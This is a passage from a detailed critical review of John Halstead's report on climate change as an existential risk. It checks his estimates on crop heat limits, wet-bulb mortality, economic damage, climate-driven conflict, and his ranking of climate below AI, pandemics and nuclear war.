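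| Region | Global warming needed in a warmer place | Global warming needed in a cooler place |
|---|---|---|
| India | 9°C (Kochi) | 10°C (New Delhi) |
| North America | 10°C (Houston) | 15°C (Calgary) |
| Europe | 10°C (Málaga) | 20°C (Edinburgh) |
| China | 11°C (Guangzhou) | 31°C (Shenyang) |
| Russia | 20°C (Moscow) | 30°C (Yakutsk) |

Halstead concludes that his worst case, warming of about 9.5°C, would be disastrous but wouldn't come close to ending agriculture. The table supports the claim about agriculture for cool regions. But it is a poor guide to how much food they would produce, because yields fall long before plants die and the method ignores drought, pests, soil and the health of farm workers. In Guangzhou, summer heat would pass the limit after only 3°C of local warming. Halstead doubts that his estimates are wrong by more than 6°C, but an error of that size could mean that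 India reaches the limit after 3 or 4°C of warming.

Halstead cites modelling that suggests crop yields would fall by 20 to 50% at 6°C of warming, and he finds it hard to see how warming could cut total production by more than half. He argues that a nuclear winter would be worse for farming because it would block sunlight and bring frost in the growing season.

Some ecologists fear that famine could come about another way, if the loss of many species made ecosystems collapse and farming fail. Halstead thinks this risk is minimal. About 95% of recorded extinctions of birds and mammals happened on islands or in Australia, mostly among species that farming elsewhere doesn't need. If every pollinating insect disappeared, crop production would fall by only about 5% in richer countries and 8% in poorer ones, since the main cereals don't need pollinators. He also points to England, where forest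 cover fell from 90% of potential farmland in 1000 BC to 2% by 1850 while food production rose enormously.

The example of England is weaker evidence than the figures on pollinators, because it shows only that one country can replace its forests with farms, not what would happen if ecosystems failed in many regions at once. Still, nobody has described in detail how species loss would destroy all the major crops, and until someone does, heat and drought are more plausible threats to the food supply.

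### Heat and the human body

Wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth and swung through the air. It measures how well sweating can cool the body. In dry air, water evaporates quickly and the reading stays well below the ordinary temperature, while in fully humid air the two are equal. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, people can't survive for more than a few hours, even in the shade with a fan and plenty of water. Outdoor labour becomes difficult or impossible above about 31°C.

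Heat kills vulnerable people well below the 35°C limit, including thousands in Europe's 2003 heatwave. Weather stations in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have already recorded readings above this limit. Researchers have found few reports of deaths from these episodes, and Halstead infers that people took precautions. That is plausible for the Emirates, but fewer than 10% of households in South Asia have air conditioning, so the lack of reports may partly reflect poor records.

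At 2.7°C of warming, parts of the tropics and subtropics would pass a wet-bulb temperature of 32°C on 1 to 10 days a year, close to conditions in the hottest parts of the Persian Gulf today. At 4.4°C, far more people would face such days. At about 11°C, most people would face lethal heat at some point in the year if they stayed where they live now. Buzan and Huber (2020) estimated that, without air conditioning or migration, people in the tropics could do only 40% of their potential work at 5°C of warming and 20% at 8°C.

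Today, heat contributes to around 500,000 deaths a year and cold to about 4.5 million. Bressler and colleagues (2021) estimated how warming would change the overall death rate, allowing for the protection that comes with higher incomes:

| Warming by 2100 | Increase in the global death rate | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7°C | about 1% | about 1 million |
| 4.4°C | 4.2% | about 5 million |

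Halstead thinks the higher figure is probably too pessimistic, partly because it assumes slow economic growth. He also argues it may miss most of the benefit of adaptation. In the study, rising incomes reduce the increase in deaths from 6.2% to 4.2%, which he attributes mainly to air conditioning. Since air conditioning explains only about a fifth of the fall in heat deaths in rich countries, he suggests the full benefit could be five times larger, enough to cancel the increase.

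Halstead's conclusion doesn't follow. Bressler and colleagues measured how deaths vary with income, and richer countries have better hospitals and healthier people as well as more air conditioners, so the estimate probably includes much of what Halstead wants to add. His point about slow growth is sounder, but he also says that inequality remains high in the most plausible economic scenario. In that scenario, almost nobody has air conditioning in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, where people would most need protection and be least able to buy it.

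### The "human climate niche"

Xu and colleagues (2020) argued that people have long been concentrated in places with an average annual temperature of around 11 to 15°C. They projected that by 2070, with very high emissions and fast population growth, a third of humanity would live in places averaging above 29°C unless people moved. Only 0.8% of the world's land is that hot today, mostly in the Sahara.

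Halstead replies that people already live through much larger temperature changes between seasons. Temperatures in Delhi range from lows of 8°C in January to highs of 40°C in summer. If every month became 4°C warmer, only May and June would be hotter than what residents already experience. He adds that population growth in hot countries accounts for much of the projected exposure, and that many people would move. With 4°C of warming, London's average temperature would be like Madrid's today, and Madrid's would be like that of Shenzhen, which already has a thriving modern economy.

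These examples show that a high annual average temperature doesn't make a city unlivable. They are less reassuring about the hottest weeks, when most heat deaths and crop damage occur. If the world warmed by 4°C, Bamako, the capital of Mali, would warm by about 6°C, and its typical daily highs would exceed those of today's hottest month for around seven months of the year. Halstead himself says billions of people might be unable to do much outside in summer.

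### Ocean currents, monsoons and rising seas

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. Warming and fresh water from melting ice make that water less dense, which slows the circulation and could stop it for centuries. Regions around the North Atlantic might then end up 1 to 2°C cooler despite global warming. Without irrigation, the share of British land suitable for arable farming would fall from 32% to 7%. Irrigation to prevent this would cost a little over £800 million a year. Halstead gives this as 0.3% of Britain's GDP, but it is about 0.04% of the £2.2 trillion GDP figure he uses, so the cost is even more manageable than he says.

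He worries more about the monsoons in West Africa and India, which a collapse would probably weaken. India gets about 70% of its annual rain from the monsoon. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, rainfall dropped by more than 30% between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and the drought contributed to a famine that killed tens of thousands of people. Without a collapse, the IPCC expects warming to bring more monsoon rain to India and the central Sahel and less to the far western Sahel, though with only medium confidence.

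Climate models put the chance of a collapse at 1 to 5% for 4°C of warming and well below 1% for 2.7°C. Halstead multiplies a 5% chance of reaching 4°C by a 5% chance of collapse at that temperature, which gives 1 in 400. This leaves out collapses at lower temperatures. If the chance were 0.5% in all the cooler futures, the total would be about 1 in 140:

(0.05 × 0.05) + (0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.007

Even that may be too low, because the models tend to make the circulation too stable and leave out meltwater from Greenland. The IPCC has only medium confidence that an abrupt collapse won't happen before 2100. Halstead acknowledges the bias but still thinks the risk is too small to change his view of the economic damage much. That is hard to justify, because he also says he can't estimate the cost of weaker monsoons.

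He is more confident about rising seas. Many coastal cities are sinking, so the average coastal resident already faces a relative sea-level rise of about 9 millimetres a year, slightly more than the 8 millimetres a year that 2.7°C of warming would add. Parts of Tokyo sank by 4 metres in the 20th century, and the city adapted. Lincke and Hinkel (2021) project that a rise of about 1 metre would force 30 to 45 million people to move over the century, mainly in Asia.

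If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, seas could rise by 5 metres in a hundred years. In one model, only half of the populated coastline would be worth defending, but that half contains more than 95% of coastal residents. The modellers doubted that politics would allow such an efficient response, even in rich countries. New Orleans had the money and technology to protect itself, yet Hurricane Katrina breached its defences and the population never fully recovered. Poor island states might have to spend several per cent of their national income every year on protection, or abandon land.

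### The economic cost

Bottom-up studies estimate the damage to each part of the economy, such as farming, energy and coastal property, and add it up. The six that Halstead compares put the cost of 4°C of warming at about 2 to 6% of world output. He thinks the best is Takakura and colleagues (2019), which estimates 6% and counts floods, hunger, lost working time and the value people place on avoiding early death. Top-down studies compare a country's economy in hot and normal years, then use the difference to predict the effect of long-term warming. The best known, by Burke and colleagues (2015), estimates a 23% loss at 4°C, with a 5% chance that it reaches 60%.

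Halstead trusts the bottom-up studies more because researchers can check each part against evidence on crops, health or flooding. He was more critical of them when their results depended on guesses about very high temperatures, but he now thinks warming above 4.4°C is unlikely. He says top-down results depend heavily on statistical choices, and that a hot year is a poor guide to a permanently hotter climate. People can adapt to a lasting change in ways they can't during one bad summer, but they can also use savings to get through a bad year, which becomes harder when every year is bad.

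The bottom-up figures are probably too low, as Halstead accepts. None of the six studies includes tipping points or war, and only two count deaths and illness as losses in their own right. Dietz and colleagues (2021) found that tipping points raise the estimated damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25%. But in their model a collapse of the Atlantic circulation benefits the economy, which he rightly finds implausible.

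Halstead's suspicion of top-down methods looked justified after a prominent study by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues was retracted. The study, published in *Nature* in 2024, projected that warming would reduce world output by 19% by 2050, according to Fergana, and by 62% by 2100. Critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan for 1995 to 1999 had distorted the results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell to 23%, according to Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*.

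Kotz and colleagues told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They revised the work, but *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction. The team retracted the paper in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The retraction shows how fragile such estimates can be, but not that the bottom-up figure is right, since 23% is the same loss that Burke and colleagues found for 4°C.

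Much of the disagreement is about whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose that without climate change, income per person would grow by about 1.9% a year, quadrupling over 75 years. If warming lowers the level of output by 5%, people stay 5% poorer than they would have been. If it instead takes half a percentage point off growth every year, they are 31% poorer after 75 years and 52% poorer after 150. For a longtermist, a lasting effect on growth would be far more serious. Halstead notes that bottom-up studies don't explicitly model such an effect, but he doubts it would be large enough to stop average living standards from rising.

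The next table applies three losses to that fourfold rise, with today's income set at 100. The last column gives the growth a country would need by 2100 to be no poorer than it is now.

| Loss from warming | Average income in 2100 | Growth needed to stay level with today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 5% |
| 25% | 300 | 33% |
| 40% | 240 | 67% |

Even a 40% loss would leave the average person more than twice as rich as today, so Halstead's conclusion about average living standards depends much more on whether growth continues than on which type of study is right. In the slowest-growing of the standard economic scenarios, average income in 2100 is not much higher than it is now, and a 25% loss could wipe out the gain.

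Some countries could end up poorer than they are today even if the world as a whole grew quickly. A country whose income rose by only 20% over the century would be 10% poorer than today if warming cut that income by 25%. Halstead accepts that warming could leave many people in slow-growing countries worse off than they are now. World output would barely change. Farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers but produces only 4% of its output, so losing half the value of every harvest would directly reduce world GDP by only about 2%.

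## Why does the report rank climate change below AI, pandemics and nuclear war?

Higher average incomes wouldn't protect the world from a major war. Halstead thinks that if warming led to human extinction or permanent collapse, it would most likely do so by contributing to a war between great powers. Such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone by itself, but countries fighting or preparing for one might develop new biological weapons or rush to build unsafe AI.

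Halstead thinks the most plausible path starts with damaged harvests in poor farming countries. These lead to civil conflict, which then draws in other states.

### From bad harvests to civil war

Wars between states are now rare, so most research on climate and conflict covers civil conflict. Researchers broadly agree that climate has so far mattered much less than poverty, weak government or a recent history of fighting. In a 2019 survey by Katharine Mach and colleagues, most experts linked climate to about 10% of the risk of civil conflict to date. Researchers disagree about how much climate will matter in the future. Halstead spends much of his chapter on the most alarming results, which come from a group of economists including Marshall Burke and Solomon Hsiang. Their main opponents work at the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

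Burke and colleagues (2009) compared each African country's hotter years with its cooler ones. For each extra degree, the chance that a country was in a civil war rose by 4.5 percentage points. They projected about 50% more civil war by 2030, even assuming strong economic growth and more democracy. Comparing a country with itself avoids mistaking other differences between countries, such as Nigeria and South Africa, for effects of climate. Halstead accepts this advantage, and he thinks the Oslo researchers never properly answered the economists' criticisms of the Oslo group's statistics.

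But Halstead finds the result fragile. The study's data ended in 2002, and over the next six years the number of major civil wars in Africa fell by about half, more than the 40% fall by 2030 at the bottom of the study's projected range. The study counted only years with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the effect almost disappears if the threshold is 500 or 2,000. The effect also depends heavily on six conflicts, all of which involved foreign intervention.

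Burke's team replied that African economies had grown much faster after 2002 and governments had become more democratic. Halstead points out that the team had expected warming to outweigh such changes. His point is a good argument against their forecast, but warming could still have made the wars that did occur more likely.

In 2015 Burke, Hsiang and Edward Miguel combined many studies and found that conflict between groups rises by 11% for each standard deviation of warming, a unit based on how much a place's temperature normally varies. Halstead objects that the studies show signs of publication bias, meaning that striking results were more likely to be published, and that the team didn't correct for it. The team also counted a study as showing conflict when it found that poor rains led to democratic reform. Halstead cuts the effect to below 5%, a reasonable guess based mainly on other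 fields, where combined estimates are often at least double the true effect.

Halstead then works out what these effects would mean in Africa after about 5°C of global warming, which he treats as eight standard deviations. By his figures, battle deaths there have been around 5,000 a year since 2000. He says the 11% effect would raise them to 40,000, but the correct result is about 11,500:

5,000 × 1.11⁸ ≈ 11,500

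With an effect of 5%, the figure is about 7,400, slightly above the 6,000 he gives. His errors don't change his conclusion that road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year worldwide, would still kill far more.

A more serious problem is that seven of the ten studies of temperature and civil conflict that Halstead counts are about Africa, while his estimate of the war risk depends on India and Pakistan. Discounting the African results therefore leaves him with very little evidence about those two countries.

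### Which great powers might fight?

Civil wars do seem to raise the risk of conflict between countries. Gleditsch and colleagues (2008) found that a civil war in one of two countries raises the chance of a military dispute between them by 50 to 80%, though such disputes include threats and clashes short of war. Refugees can also raise the risk. Idean Salehyan found that the risk of a dispute between two neighbours was about 1.2%, and that an extra 100,000 refugees added around one percentage point. In 1971, people fleeing East Pakistan helped bring about a war between India and Pakistan. Halstead expects most people displaced by the climate to stay in their own countries, so he gives this route to conflict little weight.

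Halstead gives even less weight to wars over water. Historians know of only one outright water war, between two Mesopotamian cities 4,500 years ago, while countries signed more than 3,600 water treaties between 805 and 1984. He notes that the commission managing the Indus river survived two wars between India and Pakistan. That example looks weaker since India suspended the Indus treaty in April 2025, although India was responding to a militant attack in Kashmir, not a water shortage.

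The table gives Halstead's view of the four rivalries he considers most important. The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events.

| Rivals | Metaculus forecast, August 2022 | Main causes of tension | Role of climate, according to Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 16% chance of war before 2035 | Shifting balance of power, Taiwan | Negligible |
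| US and Russia | 25% chance of war before 2050 | NATO expansion or Russian nationalism | Hard to see any |
| India and Pakistan | 61% chance of a conflict killing at least 100 people by 2050 | Kashmir, past wars | The most plausible of the four, but small |
| India and China | 20% chance of war before 2035 | Disputed border | Small, through unrest in India |

About 40% of workers in India and Pakistan are in farming, and both countries will face severe heat. The two bottom-up studies Halstead uses estimate that 4°C of warming would cut India's income per person by 8 to 15%, while the top-down study by Burke's team estimates 80%. Halstead argues that even a 40% loss would be a small factor, because a 5% chance of reaching 4°C makes the expected loss only 2%.

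That calculation leaves out every future with less than 4°C of warming, including those with 2.5°C, where the top-down study already finds a 50% loss. By using an average, it also hides the worst futures, where war would be most likely.

### How Halstead reaches 1 in 100,000

The calculation depends on how much existential risk comes from great-power war. Toby Ord put total existential risk this century at about 17% and thought that removing great-power war would cut it by around a tenth. Stephen Clare, a colleague of Halstead, estimated a 1 to 2% chance of an existential disaster from such a war. Halstead attributes part of this risk to climate change, and assumes that all of that part comes from India's conflicts with Pakistan and China. His best guess for the resulting risk is about 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000.

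The full model is in a separate file, but he lists several of the pessimistic assumptions:

- Conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10% of the AI risk from great-power war, 30% of the risk from engineered diseases and 20% of the risk from other technologies.
- Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between India and Pakistan.
- Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict there.

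Using Clare's upper figure of 2%, and 20% as a typical share for India and Pakistan, these assumptions give about 1 in 3,750:

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.20 × ⅓ ≈ 0.00027

Other assumptions, such as a higher risk from great-power war overall, must supply the rest of the 1 in 1,000.

His best guess is harder to defend. If great-power war carries a 1.5% existential risk, a climate risk of 1 in 100,000 means that warming is responsible for only one part in 1,500 of it. The figure is so low partly because Halstead gives climate no role at all in a war between the US and China or the US and Russia. Yet he describes climate as a weak influence on those conflicts, and a weak influence could still matter. Suppose a US-China war accounts for half of the 1.5%, and warming makes that war just 1% more likely:

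0.015 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.000075

That is about 1 in 13,000, more than seven times his best guess for all the conflicts combined. It is still well below his pessimistic estimate, which is the safer of his two figures to rely on.

Halstead warns that models like this can give false precision and fix a number in readers' minds even when the model is bad. He says there is "essentially no literature" on many of the inputs. He published the estimate anyway because people who leave out the numbers still judge how much each factor matters, and numbers make it easier to see where they disagree.

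### What the superforecasters thought

In the same month, the forecasting company Good Judgment published *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), which tried to answer the same question. The company asked people with unusually accurate forecasting records whether climate change would be a cause of human extinction. Climate change counted as a cause if extinction wouldn't have happened without it, even if people died from a war or pandemic.

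The combined forecast was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300, far above Halstead's estimates, but a few forecasters raised those numbers a lot. For 2100, all but one forecaster gave between 0 and 1%, and the median in that group was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasters gave 1% or less, with a median of 1 in 2,000, while one gave 55%. In a simple average, that one forecast would account for about two of the three percentage points.

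The typical forecast for 2100 is close to Halstead's, but the typical forecast for 2300 is about 25 times his direct and indirect risks combined. His figure also covers unrecoverable collapse, so a like-for-like gap would be larger. Neither comparison is fully independent, because three of the ten experts who advised Good Judgment also reviewed Halstead's report. A good record on questions about the next few years also doesn't show that someone can forecast the next three centuries.

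One superforecaster explained how the indirect risks might add up by 2100:

| Cause of extinction | Chance by 2100 | Share in which climate is a necessary condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Unknown causes | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 30% |

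The total is about 1 in 2,000. This forecaster counts climate change's contribution to every kind of disaster, whereas Halstead traces it through two particular rivalries. Another superforecaster justified the broader approach by saying that warming could weaken a society's ability to survive a disaster that warming did not cause.

### Where the next dollar should go

Halstead ranks these problems only by how much good an extra hour or dollar would do. He can therefore call climate change one of the world's most important problems, and want governments to spend more on it, while advising a donor to fund something else.

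The report ranks climate change lower partly because its estimated risk is smaller. Ord estimated the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Halstead's estimates of direct and indirect climate risk add up to about 1 in 50,000, so Ord's estimate is 5,000 times larger for AI and 50 times larger for nuclear war. On Halstead's pessimistic estimate, however, climate change and nuclear war are equally dangerous.

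Halstead told a forum commenter that he largely takes the estimates for the other risks as given, so the report's more than 400 pages on climate support only one side of the comparison. Another commenter thought that if the ranking was wrong, the error was probably in the case for AI and pandemic risk, since the gap was too large for any likely correction to the climate science to close.

Halstead says the ranking also holds for people who care only about those alive today. In 2022 he cited Metaculus forecasts that implied a 7% chance of synthetic biology killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.7% chance of it killing more than 95%. The Metaculus forecast for thermonuclear war by 2070 was 8%. A 2017 survey of AI researchers implied about a 4% chance of AI causing extinction this century, and two forecasts predicted transformative or human-level AI by around 2040.

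A rough comparison shows that this version of the argument is much less decisive. With a population of 8 billion, the synthetic biology forecasts imply at least 100 million expected deaths, and the AI survey implies about 320 million. If deaths from warming rose steadily to 1 million a year in 2100, as the mortality estimate for 2.7°C suggests, the total would be about 40 million. The synthetic biology and AI figures are around 3 and 8 times that total, far below the ratio of 5,000. The comparison also leaves out air pollution from fossil fuels, which Halstead says kills millions of people and which cutting emissions would reduce. For people alive today, his ranking therefore depends much more on how neglected the other risks are.

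To show how neglected the other risks are, Halstead asks readers to imagine that only a few hundred people thought climate change was important and that society spent $1 million on it instead of $1 trillion. He says things are this bad for the other risks, "and then some". A commenter on his forum post objected that governments already spend billions on biodefence and give nuclear weapons a great deal of attention and money. Two funders close to effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, were also spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic risks. Halstead replied, "These are good points, I will amend", but the passage is unchanged in the June 2023 copy.

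The objection weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. A few billion dollars a year is hundreds of times less than $1 trillion, though far from a million times less. The gap has also changed since 2022. The Future Fund closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and AI has received far more attention since ChatGPT was released that month. Anyone using Halstead's argument today needs new spending figures, especially for AI.

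A commenter named Karthik argued that longtermists should give climate change more weight because most economic models stop at 2100, while the damage continues for centuries. He said that ending slavery helped the long-term future by stopping a harm that would have recurred, and that cutting emissions could do the same. Halstead replied that if this century is unusually important because of AI and biotechnology, the most important question is whether climate change affects those technologies. Another reader added that with 3% annual growth, the world economy would reach about $1 quadrillion by 2100 and could afford to remove carbon on a huge scale. That is a good answer as long as growth continues, but a pandemic or war could end growth, and the survivors would still have to deal with the warming.

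### Does the report miss cascading failures?

The most persistent critics in the forum discussion were Gideon Futerman and a commenter using the name A.C. Skraeling. They argued that Halstead looks for one hazard big enough to destroy civilisation, when the real danger may come from many smaller failures that make each other worse. The harm a drought does depends on how dry it gets, how many people it reaches and how well they can cope. Warming could leave societies less able to cope with other hazards.

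Halstead replied that his categories cover every possibility, because indirect harms are those that people inflict on one another, such as war and crime, and direct harms are all the rest. Skraeling answered that sorting things by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters would also cover every possibility. Halstead said that even this would give the right total if he assessed both groups correctly. That is true, but assessing them correctly means including the ways they interact. The inputs he lists for his war model follow a single chain from climate to civil conflict to war, and don't include a pandemic or debt crisis that strikes at the same time.

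Halstead repeatedly asked for a concrete example, and Futerman eventually wrote one. In it, food production becomes concentrated in a few regions that depend on fragile defences against the climate. A disaster hits one of these regions, unrest diverts money from repairs, and a medium-sized economy collapses. An engineered pandemic then kills 1% of humanity during a severe drought. India's government falls, China cuts off a shared river, and somebody uses a tactical nuclear weapon. Markets crash, and countries can no longer afford to maintain their defences.

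Halstead did not reply to this scenario in the thread, and another reader called his silence worrying. Futerman said the scenario was only one of thousands of possible cascades and probably not the most plausible. If it needed eight steps, each with a one in three chance, its probability would be about 1 in 6,600. Thousands of such scenarios could add up to a serious risk, but many would overlap, and Futerman gave no probabilities. His example also doesn't reach extinction or permanent collapse. Neither Halstead nor his critics have shown whether the risk from cascades is negligible or large.

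Futerman also thought Halstead wrote too little about recovery after a collapse. Halstead accepts that extreme warming would make rebuilding harder, but he doubts that the warming he expects would be a large barrier, because the economic studies he trusts find fairly small losses even at 4°C. Those studies are a poor guide to recovery because they describe a world with working trade and modern farming, which the survivors of a collapse wouldn't have.

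The critics also complained that Halstead didn't engage with published work that disagreed with him, particularly Beard and colleagues (2021), Richards and colleagues (2021) and Kemp and colleagues (2022). He said he had read these papers and had removed a direct response to them from an earlier draft, but had answered many of their claims in different parts of the report. Kemp and colleagues' paper had appeared only two weeks before his report.

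He also pointed out mistakes in that paper. For example, it said that faster economic growth could make the RCP8.5 scenario 35% more likely, whereas its source gave a probability of more than 35% that the world would exceed RCP8.5. Halstead is right about this mistake, but the source's claim is more alarming than the misquoted version.

The critics had a fair complaint, because readers can't easily check a rebuttal without knowing its target. But the critics rarely identified a particular conclusion that was wrong, and one reader found almost no technical criticism in the first 60 or so comments. The argument also became personal. Halstead guessed at Skraeling's identity and later apologised. The moderators warned Skraeling about hostility and asked Halstead to stop replying in those threads.

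Futerman worried that the report would become orthodoxy among effective altruists, many of whom defer to Halstead on climate. He asked whether anyone had reviewed its overall method. Halstead first said he "didn't get any of that", then explained that he had thought the question was about negative comments. He said that many people had seen the whole report and were free to point out omissions. He also agreed to ask the reviewers whether he could publish their comments.

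One of the reviewers, the climate scientist Peter Watson, said in the discussion that he had checked his assigned parts much as he would a journal article. He hadn't really reviewed the method, and he could vouch as an expert only for some of the physical climate science. His approval is therefore good evidence for the temperature forecasts, but it doesn't support ranking climate change below AI, pandemics and nuclear war.
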